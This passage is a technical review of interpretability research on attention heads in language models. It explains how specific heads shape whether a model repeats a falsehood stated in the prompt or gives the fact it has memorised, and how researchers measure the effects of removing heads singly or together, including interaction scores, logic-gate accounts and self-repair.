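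Suppose the prompt becomes "The Colosseum is in the country of Greece. The Colosseum is in the country of", and heads that copy from the text add 5 to "Greece". If nothing else changes, "Greece" now has 12 and "Italy" still has 10, so the model repeats the falsehood.

If a negative head attends to "Greece" and lowers its logit by 3, "Greece" falls to 9 and "Italy" now has the higher logit, although its own logit has not changed. A head that recalled the fact and added 3 to "Italy" would have changed the logit difference by the same amount, so someone who measures only the difference cannot tell the two heads apart.

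### A memory head for capital cities

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) looked for attention heads that determine whether a model answers with the remembered fact or the stated falsehood. One prompt stated that the capital of Poland is London, then asked for the capital of Poland. The researchers paired 248 countries with false capitals to produce 62,992 prompts.

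Pythia models gave a country's real capital more often when the country appeared frequently in the training text. They were less likely to repeat the false city if it was common in that text, such as Beijing, than if it was rare, such as Palikir. Larger models, up to the 2.8 billion parameters tested, gave the real capital more often.

In Pythia-1.4B, the researchers calculated each head's direct contribution to the difference between the remembered and the stated city. They picked one "memory head", L15H7, and one "in-context head" in layer 19, then multiplied the value vectors of each of the two heads by a constant. They chose the constants on 200 prompts and tested them on the full set.

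| Intervention | Stated city | Remembered city |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 43% |
| Memory head multiplied by −0.7 | 86.2% | 4% |
| Memory head strengthened | not given | 50% |
| In-context head strengthened | about 12 points higher | about 20 points lower |

The first intervention has a large effect for a change to one head out of 384. But its negative multiplier reverses what the head writes instead of just switching the head off, so a head that had pushed the model towards Warsaw over London now pushes it towards London. The 86.2% therefore reflects how much the head can influence the answer, and overstates how much the model normally relies on it.

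Getting the model to give the remembered answer was much harder. Strengthening the memory head raised the share of remembered answers by only seven points. Yu and colleagues suggest that adjusting attention heads alone may not be enough, because MLP blocks store much of the model's knowledge.

To see which words L15H7 can promote, they also broke its output-value matrix into its strongest directions and converted each into tokens, many of which were geographical. The head therefore seems to carry information about places, and nothing indicates that it tracks truth in general. When they applied the same scaling to CounterFact, a collection of true and false statements on many subjects, the scaling no longer shifted the model towards the stated answer. The model gave both remembered and stated answers less often, and gave more answers that were neither.

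L15H7 might recall capitals, lower the stated city's score, or do some of both. Its geographical vocabulary is consistent with recall, but the head was selected by the difference between the two cities' scores, which doesn't distinguish among these possibilities.

### The same GPT-2 heads in IOI and in conflict prompts

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) used CounterFact to build 10,000 prompts for GPT-2 small and another 10,000 for Pythia-6.9B. The prompts had the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small ranked the false answer above the true one in 96% of cases.

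Attention seems central to this result. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) compared Pythia with Mamba, a type of language model without attention, using the same training data for both. On 31-line prompts, every attention model with at least 410 million parameters repeated the planted falsehood on at least 94.6% of items. Mamba models still gave their own answer on 20% to 68% of items, compared with at most 4.2% for Pythia.

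Ortu and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, attention blocks contributed more than MLP blocks to the false answer's lead. They then measured the direct contributions of individual heads. Wang and colleagues traced the IOI circuit in the same model, so the same head number refers to the same head in both studies.

| Head | Role in IOI | Effect on the right name in IOI | Effect in a conflict prompt |
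|---|---|---|---|
| L9H6 | Name mover | Raises it | Promotes the false answer |
| L9H9 | Name mover | Raises it | Promotes the false answer |
| L10H0 | Name mover | Raises it | Promotes the false answer |
| L10H10 | Backup head | Raises it slightly, and more once the name movers are gone | Promotes the false answer |
| L10H7 | Negative head | Lowers it | Lowers the false answer |
| L11H10 | Negative head | Lowers it | Lowers the false answer |

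These six heads all match. All three name movers promote the falsehood, and both negative heads oppose it. L10H10 also fits, since Wang and colleagues found that it attends and copies much like a name mover.

Each head does the same thing to the token it attends to in both tasks, but that token is correct in one task and wrong in the conflict prompts. In conflict prompts, the name movers therefore cause the error and the negative heads reduce it.

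The circuits are not identical, however. Ortu and colleagues report that L7H2 and L7H10 account for 75% of layer 7's support for the false answer, and neither head belongs to the IOI circuit. The IOI circuit's inhibition heads in that layer, L7H3 and L7H9, are not among the main heads they report. The two tasks seem to share the heads that write the answer, but perhaps not the earlier heads that direct them.

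L10H7 and L11H10 together supplied about 70% of the opposition to the false answer. When Ortu and colleagues ablated both heads, the share of factual answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%. The drop is proportionally large but amounts to only about 350 of the 10,000 prompts, because the model rarely gave the factual answer even before the ablation.

The two heads attended mainly to "Google", as the heads that promote it do, rather than to "iPhone", where a head that retrieved "Apple" might attend. They lowered the false answer's logit more than any other head did, and contributed less to the true answer's logit than the average for their layers. Ortu and colleagues therefore attribute the fact's success mainly to these heads suppressing the false answer.

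They then multiplied the attention weight from the final position to the false answer by 5 to strengthen this effect. In GPT-2 small, factual answers rose from 4% to about 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to heads L17H28, L20H18 and L21H8 raised factual answers from 30% to about 50%.

### When the stated answer is true

Strengthening either a head that suppresses falsehoods or one that suppresses copied answers should make the model give the remembered fact more often on these prompts. When the prompt states the truth, only strengthening the head that suppresses copied answers should make the true answer less likely.

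In the Colosseum example, suppose the copying heads again add 5 to whichever country the prompt states, and the negative head subtracts 3 from it:

| Strength of the negative head | Prompt states "Greece" | Prompt states "Italy" |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Italy 10, Greece 12 | Italy 15, Greece 7 |
| Normal | Italy 10, Greece 9 | Italy 12, Greece 7 |
| Five times normal | Italy 10, Greece −3 | Italy 0, Greece 7 |

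At normal strength, the head corrects for the falsehood in the false prompt without visibly harming the answer to the true one. At five times that strength, it also removes the right answer when the prompt supplies it.

In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues ran this test on the models and heads that Ortu and colleagues had studied. They first repeated the original intervention in GPT-2 small, with more settings:

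| Attention to the false answer multiplied by | Factual answers out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65 |
| 1 (no change) | 412 |
| 2 | 1,377 |
| 5 | 5,032 |
| 10 | 5,274 |
| 100 | 70 |

The intervention works on false statements, but its effect depends on which heads it targets. When it was applied to randomly chosen heads in the same layers, with multipliers up to 10, the model mostly kept repeating the falsehood.

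At a multiplier of 100, the model gives almost no factual answers because it mostly predicts something that is neither the fact nor the falsehood. The researchers scaled one attention weight without reducing the others, so a large multiplier makes the head write a far larger vector than it normally would. Scaling random heads by more than 10 also started to produce poor predictions. The drop in factual answers at 100 is therefore weak evidence about the heads' normal role.

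Campregher and colleagues then replaced each false answer in the prompts with the true one, so that the model only had to repeat a correct statement. The share of correct answers fell steadily as the multiplier rose. In GPT-2 small, it dropped below 90% at a multiplier of 5 and below 70% at 10. In Pythia-6.9B, it was also below 70% at 10, and most of the wrong answers were "the" or "also".

This rules out the idea that the heads suppress only answers that contradict facts the model has learned. It fits copy suppression, which does not depend on whether the repeated token is true. The name "factual recall heads", which Campregher and colleagues quote from Ortu and colleagues, is therefore misleading, although Ortu and colleagues had already recognised that the heads work by suppression.

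The test does not rule out that the heads lower a stated truth less than a stated falsehood. Percentages of correct answers cannot reveal this difference, because a true answer starts with support from both copying and recall. Comparing how far the heads lower the same word when it is true and when it is false would show whether the difference exists.

Changes of wording also supported the copying account. In one variant, the false statement began with "Consider" and named the subject before describing it, while the sentence to complete kept its usual form. This mismatch should make exact copying harder, and GPT-2 small gave 2,186 factual answers even without intervention and 7,651 with a multiplier of 5. When both sentences used the "Consider" form, it gave only 45 without intervention and at most 4,481 with intervention.

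### Answers hidden in the subject

Suppressing the false answer makes the model more likely to give another one, and in many of these prompts the true answer was easy to find. In 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name contained the true answer, as an Apple product's name might contain "Apple". The intervention changed only the attention to the false answer, so the model could still copy the true one from the subject.

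Campregher and colleagues found that, at a multiplier of 10, GPT-2 small gave the fact on 71% of prompts whose subject contained the answer, but on only 23% of the others. On those other prompts, 45% of its predictions were neither the fact nor the falsehood.

Multiplying these rates by the number of prompts gives about 4,400 factual answers on prompts whose subject contains the answer and about 870 on the rest. More than four-fifths of the factual answers therefore came from prompts that contained the answer. Some of these may still be recall, since a model can store the fact that Apple makes a product even when the prompt includes the name. But the total of 5,274 cannot be treated as a count of facts retrieved from memory.

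The results for Pythia-6.9B are better evidence of recall. Only 2,855 of its 10,000 prompts had the answer in the subject, and the gap between the two kinds of prompt was much smaller. When the subject did not contain the answer, the intervention raised the share of factual answers from about 30% to about 40%. Those facts had to come from the weights, even if the heads helped only by making the false answer less likely.

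Ortu and colleagues meant to include only facts that each model completed correctly when the prompt contained no falsehood. A second replication, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025), also found that the true answer was GPT-2 small's top prediction for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. For Pythia-6.9B, the figure was 9,137. In nearly half of the GPT-2 prompts, therefore, the falsehood was not overriding the model's first choice.

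Dotsinski and colleagues filtered the prompts properly and still reproduced the main findings about heads in both models. Those findings do not depend on the faulty selection, though the exact percentages might.

They also sorted the original GPT-2 prompts by subject. Two categories, vehicles and computing, made up over half of the prompts, and the intervention was ineffective in categories with few prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, one head (L27H20) strongly promoted the false answer, but support for the fact was spread across several heads. A pair of opposing heads as prominent as L10H7 and L11H10 may be unique to GPT-2 small.

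### Heads that change sides with the topic

Averaging over mixed topics can also hide some heads completely. Campregher and colleagues grouped the prompts by answer type, such as location, language or organisation, and measured how strongly each head promoted the false answer over the true one.

In GPT-2 small, each main head always favored the same kind of answer, either the remembered fact or the stated falsehood, though the strength of its effect varied. The type of answer mattered more than the type of subject, but the comparison used only 124 prompts in each group.

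In Pythia-6.9B, some heads were strong on one topic and nearly inactive on another. L20H18, the head that most favoured the fact overall, was important for locations and languages but not for organisations. Its weights promote words related to places and languages, which fits that pattern.

L24H5 supported the falsehood when the answer was a location and the fact when the answer was a language. L18H10 also supported different sides on different topics. Across all prompts, the average contribution to the difference was only 0.03 for L24H5 and 0.00 for L18H10, so an ordinary search would have missed both heads. L24H5's contribution had a standard deviation of 0.78, so its effect on individual prompts could be much larger than its average.

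L24H5's weights mostly promote words connected with English-speaking Commonwealth countries. One possible explanation is that the head promotes these words wherever they are relevant, which helps whichever answer is closer to them. The researchers did not test this explanation, but if it is right, L24H5 has no fixed role in the conflict between memory and context.

Campregher and colleagues suggest that heads become more specialised as models grow. Their comparison supports this only weakly, because GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B differ in architecture and training data as well as size. The finding that a head can promote the remembered fact on one topic and the stated falsehood on another is better supported, since it comes from comparing topics within one model.

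### What "factual recall head" can mean

L10H7 and L11H10 read the answer given in the text and lower its score. When a prompt states a falsehood, strengthening these heads therefore makes factual answers more common. The name is accurate only as a description of that result, because the heads do not store facts, look them up or distinguish true statements from false ones.

The subject heads in Pythia-2.8B fit the name better, because they read the subject and promote the right answer. But even these heads do not select facts by relevance, since they also promote "basketball" on a question about countries. The output depends on the sum of many contributions, so it can be correct without any single head representing the fact as the correct answer.

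A convincing recall head would have to raise the true answer's own logit, not only the difference between two answers' logits. It would also have to draw that information from the subject when the subject's name does not contain the answer, and strengthening it should not harm the answer when the prompt states the truth. L15H7 in Pythia-1.4B may meet these conditions for capital cities, but Yu and colleagues did not test whether it does.

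Conflicts between two remembered answers may be harder to control through a few heads, because the prompt contains neither answer for a head to copy or suppress. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) studied models that had learned contradictory facts in training. Patching the top five heads in a single layer was not enough to steer the output, but patching a similar number chosen from several layers worked better. The important heads were especially spread out in GPT-2 XL. Scaling two heads may therefore change GPT-2 small's answers easily because one of the competing answers is copied from the prompt, not because only a few heads handle recall.

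Strengthening negative heads is also a poor general method for making a model truthful. It helps when the prompt is wrong but does harm when it is right, so a developer would need to know in advance whether the prompt is right. Many practical prompts contain documents the model is supposed to trust, and strengthening these heads could suppress correct answers on those prompts.

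## The same heads under different prompts and instructions

The effect of head L24H5 in Pythia-6.9B reverses direction depending on the topic, so a head's label may describe the test prompts as much as the head. Researchers can test this by keeping the same heads, changing only the text or the instruction, and measuring each head's effect again. The weights are the same in every run, so any change in the effect must come from the input.

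### Three reasons a head's effect can change

The head may perform a different operation on a different prompt. For example, the same weights could copy a city's name when the head attends to a city and produce a country's capital when it attends to a country.

A head may also perform the same operation on different inputs. In GPT-2 small, L10H7 suppresses the correct name in an IOI prompt and a false answer in a conflict prompt.

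Finally, later parts of the model may use the head's output differently. In IOI, for instance, the inhibition heads use the induction heads' output as a position rather than as a next word.

Ablation alone cannot separate these explanations because it measures the total effect of removing a head, including how later components respond. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit of "Paris" on two prompts. On the first, removing it lowers the logit by 2. On the second, a later head responds to the removal by adding 3, so the logit rises by 1. Ablation makes the head appear to support "Paris" on the first prompt and oppose it on the second, even though it adds 2 on both. Measuring the head's direct contribution on each prompt would show that it is the same. Inserting the same head output into the model's run on each prompt would test whether later components respond to it differently.

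### Memory heads and context heads

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* that some heads retrieve answers from the model's weights and others retrieve them from the prompt. They gave GPT-2 XL and GPT-J prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?", using only facts that the model knew. They looked for "memory heads", which retrieve "Paris", and "context heads", which retrieve "Rome".

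Jin and colleagues estimated each head's importance for each answer from its output and the gradient. A head's memory score was its importance for the remembered answer minus its importance for the stated one, and its context score reversed the subtraction. They labelled the top 5% of heads on each score, or 60 of the 1,200 in GPT-2 XL, as memory heads and context heads respectively. This estimate ignores sign, so a head that strongly opposes an answer can also score highly. However, the two groups tended to promote different answers when the researchers converted their outputs into tokens. They concluded that the two groups may be mutually exclusive during a conflict.

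A second ranking of the heads, by path patching, kept the sign of each head's effect and so separated heads that support an answer from heads that work against it. Zeroing the heads that worked most against the remembered capital raised the share of answers giving that capital from 49.7% to 93.7% across eight models. Doing the same for the capital stated in the prompt raised its share from 50.3% to 88.8%.

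Heads chosen using prompts about capitals also affected answers on other topics, though unevenly. In GPT-2 XL, pruning these heads raised the share of remembered answers from 42% to 74% for official languages, but only from 37% to 51% for countries.

In another experiment, Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL prompts that contained both the true capital and a false one, and it gave the true capital 97.6% of the time. Blocking its attention to different words suggested that it was copying the answer from the prompt instead of extracting it from the country's name. The same correct answer can therefore come from memory on one prompt and from copying on another, which complicates the division between the two. Jin and colleagues also warn that the heads they identified may have other functions, which pruning could damage.

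### When one false sentence becomes a passage

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested whether the labels hold for a more elaborate falsehood. They posed each question with no false statement, with a single false sentence, and with a coherent false passage. For example, the passage might state that Beijing is the capital of France and then praise its culture and landmarks.

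They first set whole attention blocks and MLP blocks in Gemma-2b to zero, one at a time. Nearly every removal made the right capital less likely on the plain question but more likely after the passage. The results were mixed after the single sentence. Removing a block made the right capital more likely in all three versions for only six attention blocks and one MLP block.

Part of this pattern is unavoidable. The researchers used only capitals that Gemma-2b named correctly when asked the plain question, so there was limited room for improvement on that question. After the passage, the probability of the right capital averaged only 0.03, so it could hardly fall further.

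The results for individual heads are harder to dismiss. The table shows the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the stated answer when the prompt contained a single false sentence, and the effect of removing the same heads when it contained a passage instead.

| Head removed | Stated answer, one sentence | Remembered answer, one sentence | Stated answer, passage | Remembered answer, passage |
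|---|---|---|---|---|
| L8H0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| L15H6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| L9H3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| L13H5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

L9H3 and L13H5 reverse. With one false sentence, each helps the model resist the falsehood. With a passage, each helps the falsehood win. Heads selected for extreme effects on one set of prompts often have weaker effects on another, but that would not explain reversals this large. (Li and colleagues call all four "context heads". In Jin and colleagues' terms they would be closer to memory heads, because removing them makes the stated answer more likely.)

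Li and colleagues infer that influential heads contribute to both memory and context. That may be true, but the table shows only the total effect of removing each head. L9H3 might write something different after a passage, or later heads might respond differently when it is removed. Measuring L9H3's direct contribution on both prompts would help distinguish these possibilities.

Pruning a group of heads can still work even when some heads reverse. Li and colleagues applied Jin and colleagues' method to Gemma-2b, using 200 examples about capitals to choose the heads. After pruning, the model gave the right capital on 88.1% of passages about capitals, but it never gave the right author on passages about books. In this test, changing the topic did more harm than lengthening the falsehood.

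### Why helpful changes stop adding up

Li and colleagues next removed heads one at a time to find those whose removal made the remembered capital more likely after a passage. They then removed several of the heads with the largest effects at once and measured the probability of that capital on new examples.

| Heads removed | Probability of the remembered capital |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03 |
| Best one | 0.12 |
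| Best three | 0.24 |
| Best ten | 0.14 |

Removing any one of the heads helped, but removing ten helped less than removing three. This is probably because removing an early head changes the input to later ones. A later head that was supporting the falsehood may begin to support the fact, so removing it too makes the result worse.

Their remedy, Just Run Twice (JuICE), uses each head's output from before anything changed:

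1. Take four example questions, each in the plain, single-sentence and passage versions.
2. Strengthen and weaken every head separately, and record how the probability of the desired answer changes. Discard any change that does harm on any of the three versions. Keep the five best heads to strengthen and the five best to weaken, or ten of each in larger models.
3. Run the model normally on a new prompt and save the outputs of the chosen heads.
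4. Run it again on the same prompt. Add a positive multiple of the saved output to each head in the first group, and a negative multiple to each head in the second.

A simpler method would run the model once and scale each head's current output. The difference is clearest with a multiplier of −1:

one run: current output − current output = 0

two runs: current output − saved output

Both methods give zero for the earliest head they change, because nothing before it has changed. They can differ for later heads. Suppose a later head adds 5 to "Beijing" in the normal run, but adds 4 to "Paris" once an earlier head has changed. The one-run method removes the 4 for "Paris", while the two-run method keeps it and also subtracts 5 from "Beijing".

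Li and colleagues prove that this can happen in a two-layer model with one head per layer. The first head copies information about the previous token. The second can either continue a repeated pattern, as an induction head does, or recall a fact about a subject. When a prompt calls for both, the fact wins if

e^(C₂) · C₄ > e^(C₁) · C₃

C₁ and C₂ measure how strongly the second head matches the token to copy and the subject, respectively. C₃ and C₄ measure how strongly it writes the copied token and the fact. Copying and recalling the fact compete for the second head's attention. If the copied token is winning, removing the first head disables pattern matching, so the second head recalls the fact. Removing both heads loses the fact, but subtracting the second head's saved output preserves it.

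Here a single head performs two operations. The proof shows that such a head is possible, and a simplified version of training can produce one. The proof does not show that L9H3 or L13H5 works this way.

The practical results are strong. The table gives Gemma-2b's average accuracy on six topics after the researchers chose the heads using only capitals.

| Method | No falsehood | One false sentence | False passage |
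|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Jin and colleagues' pruning | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| One run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
| Two runs | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |

Across six models, the second run added between 3 and 21 points on passages. This supports the account that heads change roles but does not prove it, because subtracting the head outputs saved during the first run, when the model favored the falsehood, might help even if no head changed roles.

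### Contradictions within the model's own memory

Roles can also be hard to separate when both competing answers come from training. *Where Knowledge Collides* created such conflicts with biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of the people had a second biography that changed one detail, such as their university. The study trained four models on these texts, then asked each for the disputed detail.

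In GPT-2 XL, the conflict became visible in the late layers. The researchers used the logit lens to compare the model with a version trained without the contradictions. In both versions, predictions became steadily more certain up to layer 40 of 48. After that, predictions became less certain in the model trained on the contradictions, while those in the other version kept converging on one answer.

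For each person, the researchers found the 30 heads that contributed most directly to each of the two answers. Many heads appeared in both groups, and removing them left an average of only 7 to 14 heads for the invented people, depending on the model, and 5 to 11 for conflicts about real people and events.

The overlap usually made JuICE less effective when they used it to strengthen the heads for the answer that the model had not given. Strengthening all 30 heads changed the answer in 84% to 99% of the invented cases and 48% to 78% of the real ones. Leaving out the shared heads improved the result in seven of eight comparisons and made no difference in the other. A shared head raises both answers, so strengthening it does little to favour one.

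These contributions are direct, so the head's support for both answers does not depend on later parts of the model. But the head does not necessarily store both facts. It might raise the logit of every university, much as the relation heads in Pythia-2.8B raise the logit of every country.

The researchers also looked for heads that might settle such conflicts in general. They selected the 5 to 27 heads per model that ranked among the top contributors in at least half of the cases. Replacing these heads' outputs with those from the model trained without contradictions changed 5% to 52% of answers about invented people and 3% to 29% of answers about real facts. Which heads matter seems to depend heavily on the fact, although a more careful search could still find a general mechanism.

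### The same question in different words

Whether a model answers from memory or context also depends on details that have little to do with the fact being asked about. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated Yu and colleagues' experiment on capitals with 31 models of up to 32 billion parameters, and added five topics. They measured the models' answers and did not intervene on heads, so their study shows how much behaviour an account based on heads has to explain.

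Larger models gave the remembered answer more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 across all topics, partly because they can recall more of the facts. When the prompt contained no false statement, the smallest Pythia model tested recalled 13% of the facts and the largest recalled 53%. A small model that repeats a falsehood may have no remembered answer to give instead.

Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, had no consistent effect on the share of remembered answers. It lowered the share by an average of 12.7 points in Qwen3 models and raised it by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3. Every model received plain text without the usual chat formatting, so these figures may not match how the assistants behave in conversation.

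Irrelevant text could matter as much as a supporting passage. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question. In Pythia-2.8B, the share of answers that repeated the falsehood rose from 29% to 93%. When they put the same text before the false statement, the share was 41%. If induction heads simply favoured recent text, the share should have been higher in this second arrangement, where the falsehood was right next to the question. In other model families, the filler often weakened the falsehood's effect, by up to 39 points in one Ministral-3 model. A coherent passage that supported the falsehood strengthened its effect in all 31 models, though in some only slightly.

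The wording of the question had the largest effect. After a prompt stated a false capital, Qwen3-14B favoured the remembered capital on 0% of prompts in a question-and-answer format. It did so on 95% when the prompt continued with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" or its equivalent for another country. The paper's abstract gives the maximum effect as 80 points, which matches an earlier test on Pythia models alone. The 95-point figure comes from the later test on all 31 models and is the right one for the whole study.

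These swings are a problem for head labels based on one template. Jin and colleagues calculated their memory scores from prompts on which the model gave the remembered answer. Qwen3-14B would have given that answer on almost no prompts in the question-and-answer format, but on many in the "Of course" format. A ranking of heads from either format could reflect the prompt's wording as well as the heads' usual function.

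However, the swings do not show that any heads reversed, because Fouilhé and colleagues counted only which answer the model favoured. If the model favours one answer only slightly on most prompts, a modest change in the strength of a few heads could change the favoured answer on nearly all of them. To justify a general label, researchers would have to measure the same heads under several wordings, including some without a false statement.

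### The same facts under two instructions

Changing a falsehood into a passage also changes the words that heads can attend to. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, avoided this by keeping the facts the same and changing only the instruction. Each prompt described a small graph by stating whether A connected to B, B to C, and A to C. One instruction asked whether A connected to C through B, and the other asked whether A connected directly to C.

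In each of five models, they followed three attention heads and one later point in the residual stream. They measured how strongly each affected the later ones:

influence of i on j = (zⱼ⁺ − zⱼ⁻) / 2δ

Here i is the earlier component, and δ is the size of a push to its output, set at two standard deviations. The terms zⱼ⁺ and zⱼ⁻ are the values at the later component j after pushes in opposite directions. Both values are measured along a fixed direction, in standard deviations. If the two pushes produce values of 0.05 and −0.03, the influence is 0.08 / 4 = 0.02. The rest of the model stays active, so the influence includes effects that pass through other components.

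The instruction changed these values. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, when the question changed from the path to the direct connection, the first head's influence on the third rose from 0.011 to 0.024, and its influence on the second went from −0.015 to 0.001. These changes are proportionally large, but the influences are small, because a push of one standard deviation moved the later heads by a few hundredths at most.

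To see what a change of task does inside the model, Mohapatra and Bassett ran a second experiment in which they instructed Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B to read either fact 1 or fact 2. They calculated the average difference between the residual streams under the two instructions and added it just before layer 12, without changing the written instruction. Both models switched to the other fact's answer on all 512 prompts where the two answers differed. Random edits of the same size never changed an answer.

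The heads also switched which fact they responded to, as measured by the mean squared change in each head's output when a fact went from absent to present. For L32H7 in Gemma, this change was 16.4 for fact 1 and 0.2 for fact 2 before the edit, and 0.1 for fact 1 and 16.7 for fact 2 after it. A researcher who had seen only the results from before the edit might have called L32H7 a head for fact 1.

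The best explanation for this switch is that L32H7 received different input. The edit came 20 layers earlier, and most heads in the last third of both models switched in the same way. Such a uniform change would be surprising if each late head had its own mechanism for choosing a fact, so earlier parts of the model probably select the fact and the late heads respond to that selection. Restoring the output of L32H7 alone to its value before the edit reversed only 1.6% of the shift in the answer, so this head mostly reflects the choice rather than determining it.

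Later heads might also respond differently to the same change in an earlier one. To test this, Mohapatra and Bassett built two linear maps for each prompt, one before the edit and one after, to estimate how a change in the second head's output would change the third head's output. They then replaced the second head's output with its output on a prompt that differed in one fact, and used the maps to predict the third head's response. In Gemma, the map for the matching condition had a mean squared error 53.6% lower than the average of the two maps, but in Qwen it was only 5.0% lower.

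The raw errors put these percentages in perspective:

| Prediction | Error in Gemma | Error in Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| No response | 0.0408 | 0.1240 |
| Average of the two maps | 0.0161 | 0.1052 |
| Map for the matching condition | 0.0075 | 0.1000 |

Compared with predicting no response, the matching map reduced the error by about 82% in Gemma but only about 19% in Qwen. A linear map describes the link between the two heads poorly in Qwen under either condition, so the small gain there doesn't show that the link stayed the same.

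The most direct test of different use applied exactly the same push to the second head in two contexts. The researchers trained both models further on graph questions and asked them whether two connections were both present. The first connection was absent in both contexts, so the answer was always "false". The second was present in just one context, so the first could affect the answer only in that context.

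The push represented the first connection changing from absent to present. When that change could affect the answer, the third head's mean squared response was 1.40 times as large in Gemma, and 1.53 times as large in Qwen, as when it could not. The push was identical in both cases, so the difference must come from how the rest of the model handled it. In Gemma, however, the effect appeared for only one of the two connections after the researchers subtracted the results of control pushes.

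A similar test could help explain the reversals in Gemma-2b. It would insert L9H3's output from a single-sentence prompt into a passage prompt. If that output then favoured the falsehood, later parts of the model would be using the same output differently. If it still favoured the fact, the reversal would more likely come from what L9H3 reads and writes after a passage.

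## Removing several components at once

Removing one head cannot show whether a second head could do the same job. To find out, researchers remove the two heads separately and together, and compare the damage:

interaction score = damage from removing both − damage from removing A − damage from removing B

Damage here means the fall in the logit difference. In these invented examples, two heads together produce a logit difference of 4.

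| What the behaviour requires | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| Either head | 0 | 0 | 4 | +4 |
| Nothing in particular (the heads add 2 each) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

A negative score has more than one explanation. The heads may work in series, as an inhibition head and a name mover do in IOI, so that removing either one breaks the computation. But two heads that do the same work in parallel can also get a negative score. Suppose each adds 2 to some feature, and a later neuron responds only if the total exceeds 3. Removing either head silences the neuron, so removing both does no more damage than removing one.

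The score also depends on what the researcher measures. If only two answers are possible, removing one of the two heads that add 2 each lowers the probability of the right answer from 98% to 88%, and removing both lowers it to 50%. Measured in probability, the separate damages are about 10 points each and the joint damage is 48, for a score of +28. The heads seem to back each other up, although their contributions to the logits are independent.

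Some papers call a positive score "redundancy", because either head can perform the task alone, and others call it "synergy", because the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects. The same word can therefore refer to opposite signs in different papers, so readers need to check each paper's formula.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the three cases in the table as logic gates. In each gate, several components send their outputs to a later one, the receiver. The receiver needs all of its inputs in an AND gate, while any one of them is enough in an OR gate. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes separately.

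Corrupting one input at a time misses OR gates, and restoring one at a time misses AND gates, for the reasons Heimersheim and Nanda gave. Both methods find ADDER gates. Chen and colleagues use this to explain why most published circuit-tracing methods, which corrupt parts of a normal run, produce incomplete circuits.

Different search methods miss different connections. A greedy search tests connections one at a time and permanently discards those that seem not to matter. If either of two connections is enough to produce the behaviour, the search discards the first one it tests and then has to keep the second, so the order of the search determines which one ends up in the circuit. Plain attribution patching misses both because it estimates every effect from the intact model. A circuit with only one of the two can still reproduce the behaviour, so testing the circuit by itself will not reveal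 that the other is missing.

Chen and colleagues traced circuits by corruption and by restoration, kept about the same number of connections in each, and compared them. They labelled a connection "AND" if only corruption found it, "OR" if only restoration found it, and "ADDER" if both did. They checked these labels on IOI in GPT-2 small. Removing one OR connection barely changed the model's predictions. Removing two AND connections to the same receiver did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER connections did much more. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same role in the IOI circuit, while AND gates usually joined heads with different roles.

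The combined circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as ordinary circuits of the same size, but removing them did more damage, as expected if they include more of the alternatives. The number of gates of each type is weaker evidence about the model because it depends on the method used to find the circuits. A greedy search found nearly equal numbers of the three types, while a method that learns which connections to keep found mostly ADDER gates. The comparison also mislabels some ADDER connections as AND or OR if one of the two circuits is much larger than the other.

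### Synergy in the activity of heads

"Synergy" also has a meaning that does not involve removing components. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) recorded the size of each attention head's output while models generated 100-token responses. They split the information that each pair of heads carries over time into redundant information, which either head provides alone, and synergistic information, which the two provide only together. Their example of synergy is depth perception, because neither eye alone captures the three-dimensional structure of a scene.

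Pairs involving heads in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, and those involving early and late heads were mostly redundant. The pattern appeared in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model when the researchers measured its expert modules instead of heads. It was absent in Pythia-1B at the start of training. Removing the most synergistic heads first changed the models' output more than removing heads in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads lowered scores on a mathematics benchmark more than adding it to random heads. Adding it to the most redundant heads did the least harm.

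These results do not show whether any interaction score is positive or negative, because the measure uses only the size of a head's output and the experiments did not compare the damage from removing heads together with the damage from removing each one separately. Middle layers might also matter more for reasons unrelated to synergy, so random heads from the same layers would be a better control.

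### Self-repair across ordinary text

Self-repair produces positive interaction scores. Removing the main component does little damage because others compensate for it, and removing those as well does much more. The backup heads in IOI were the first known case. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect between whole layers in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. When they replaced one attention layer's output with its output from other prompts, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, also compensated by lowering it less.

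Training with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, could plausibly teach a model to keep backups. But dropout cannot be the whole explanation, because McGrath and colleagues found the effect in models trained without it.

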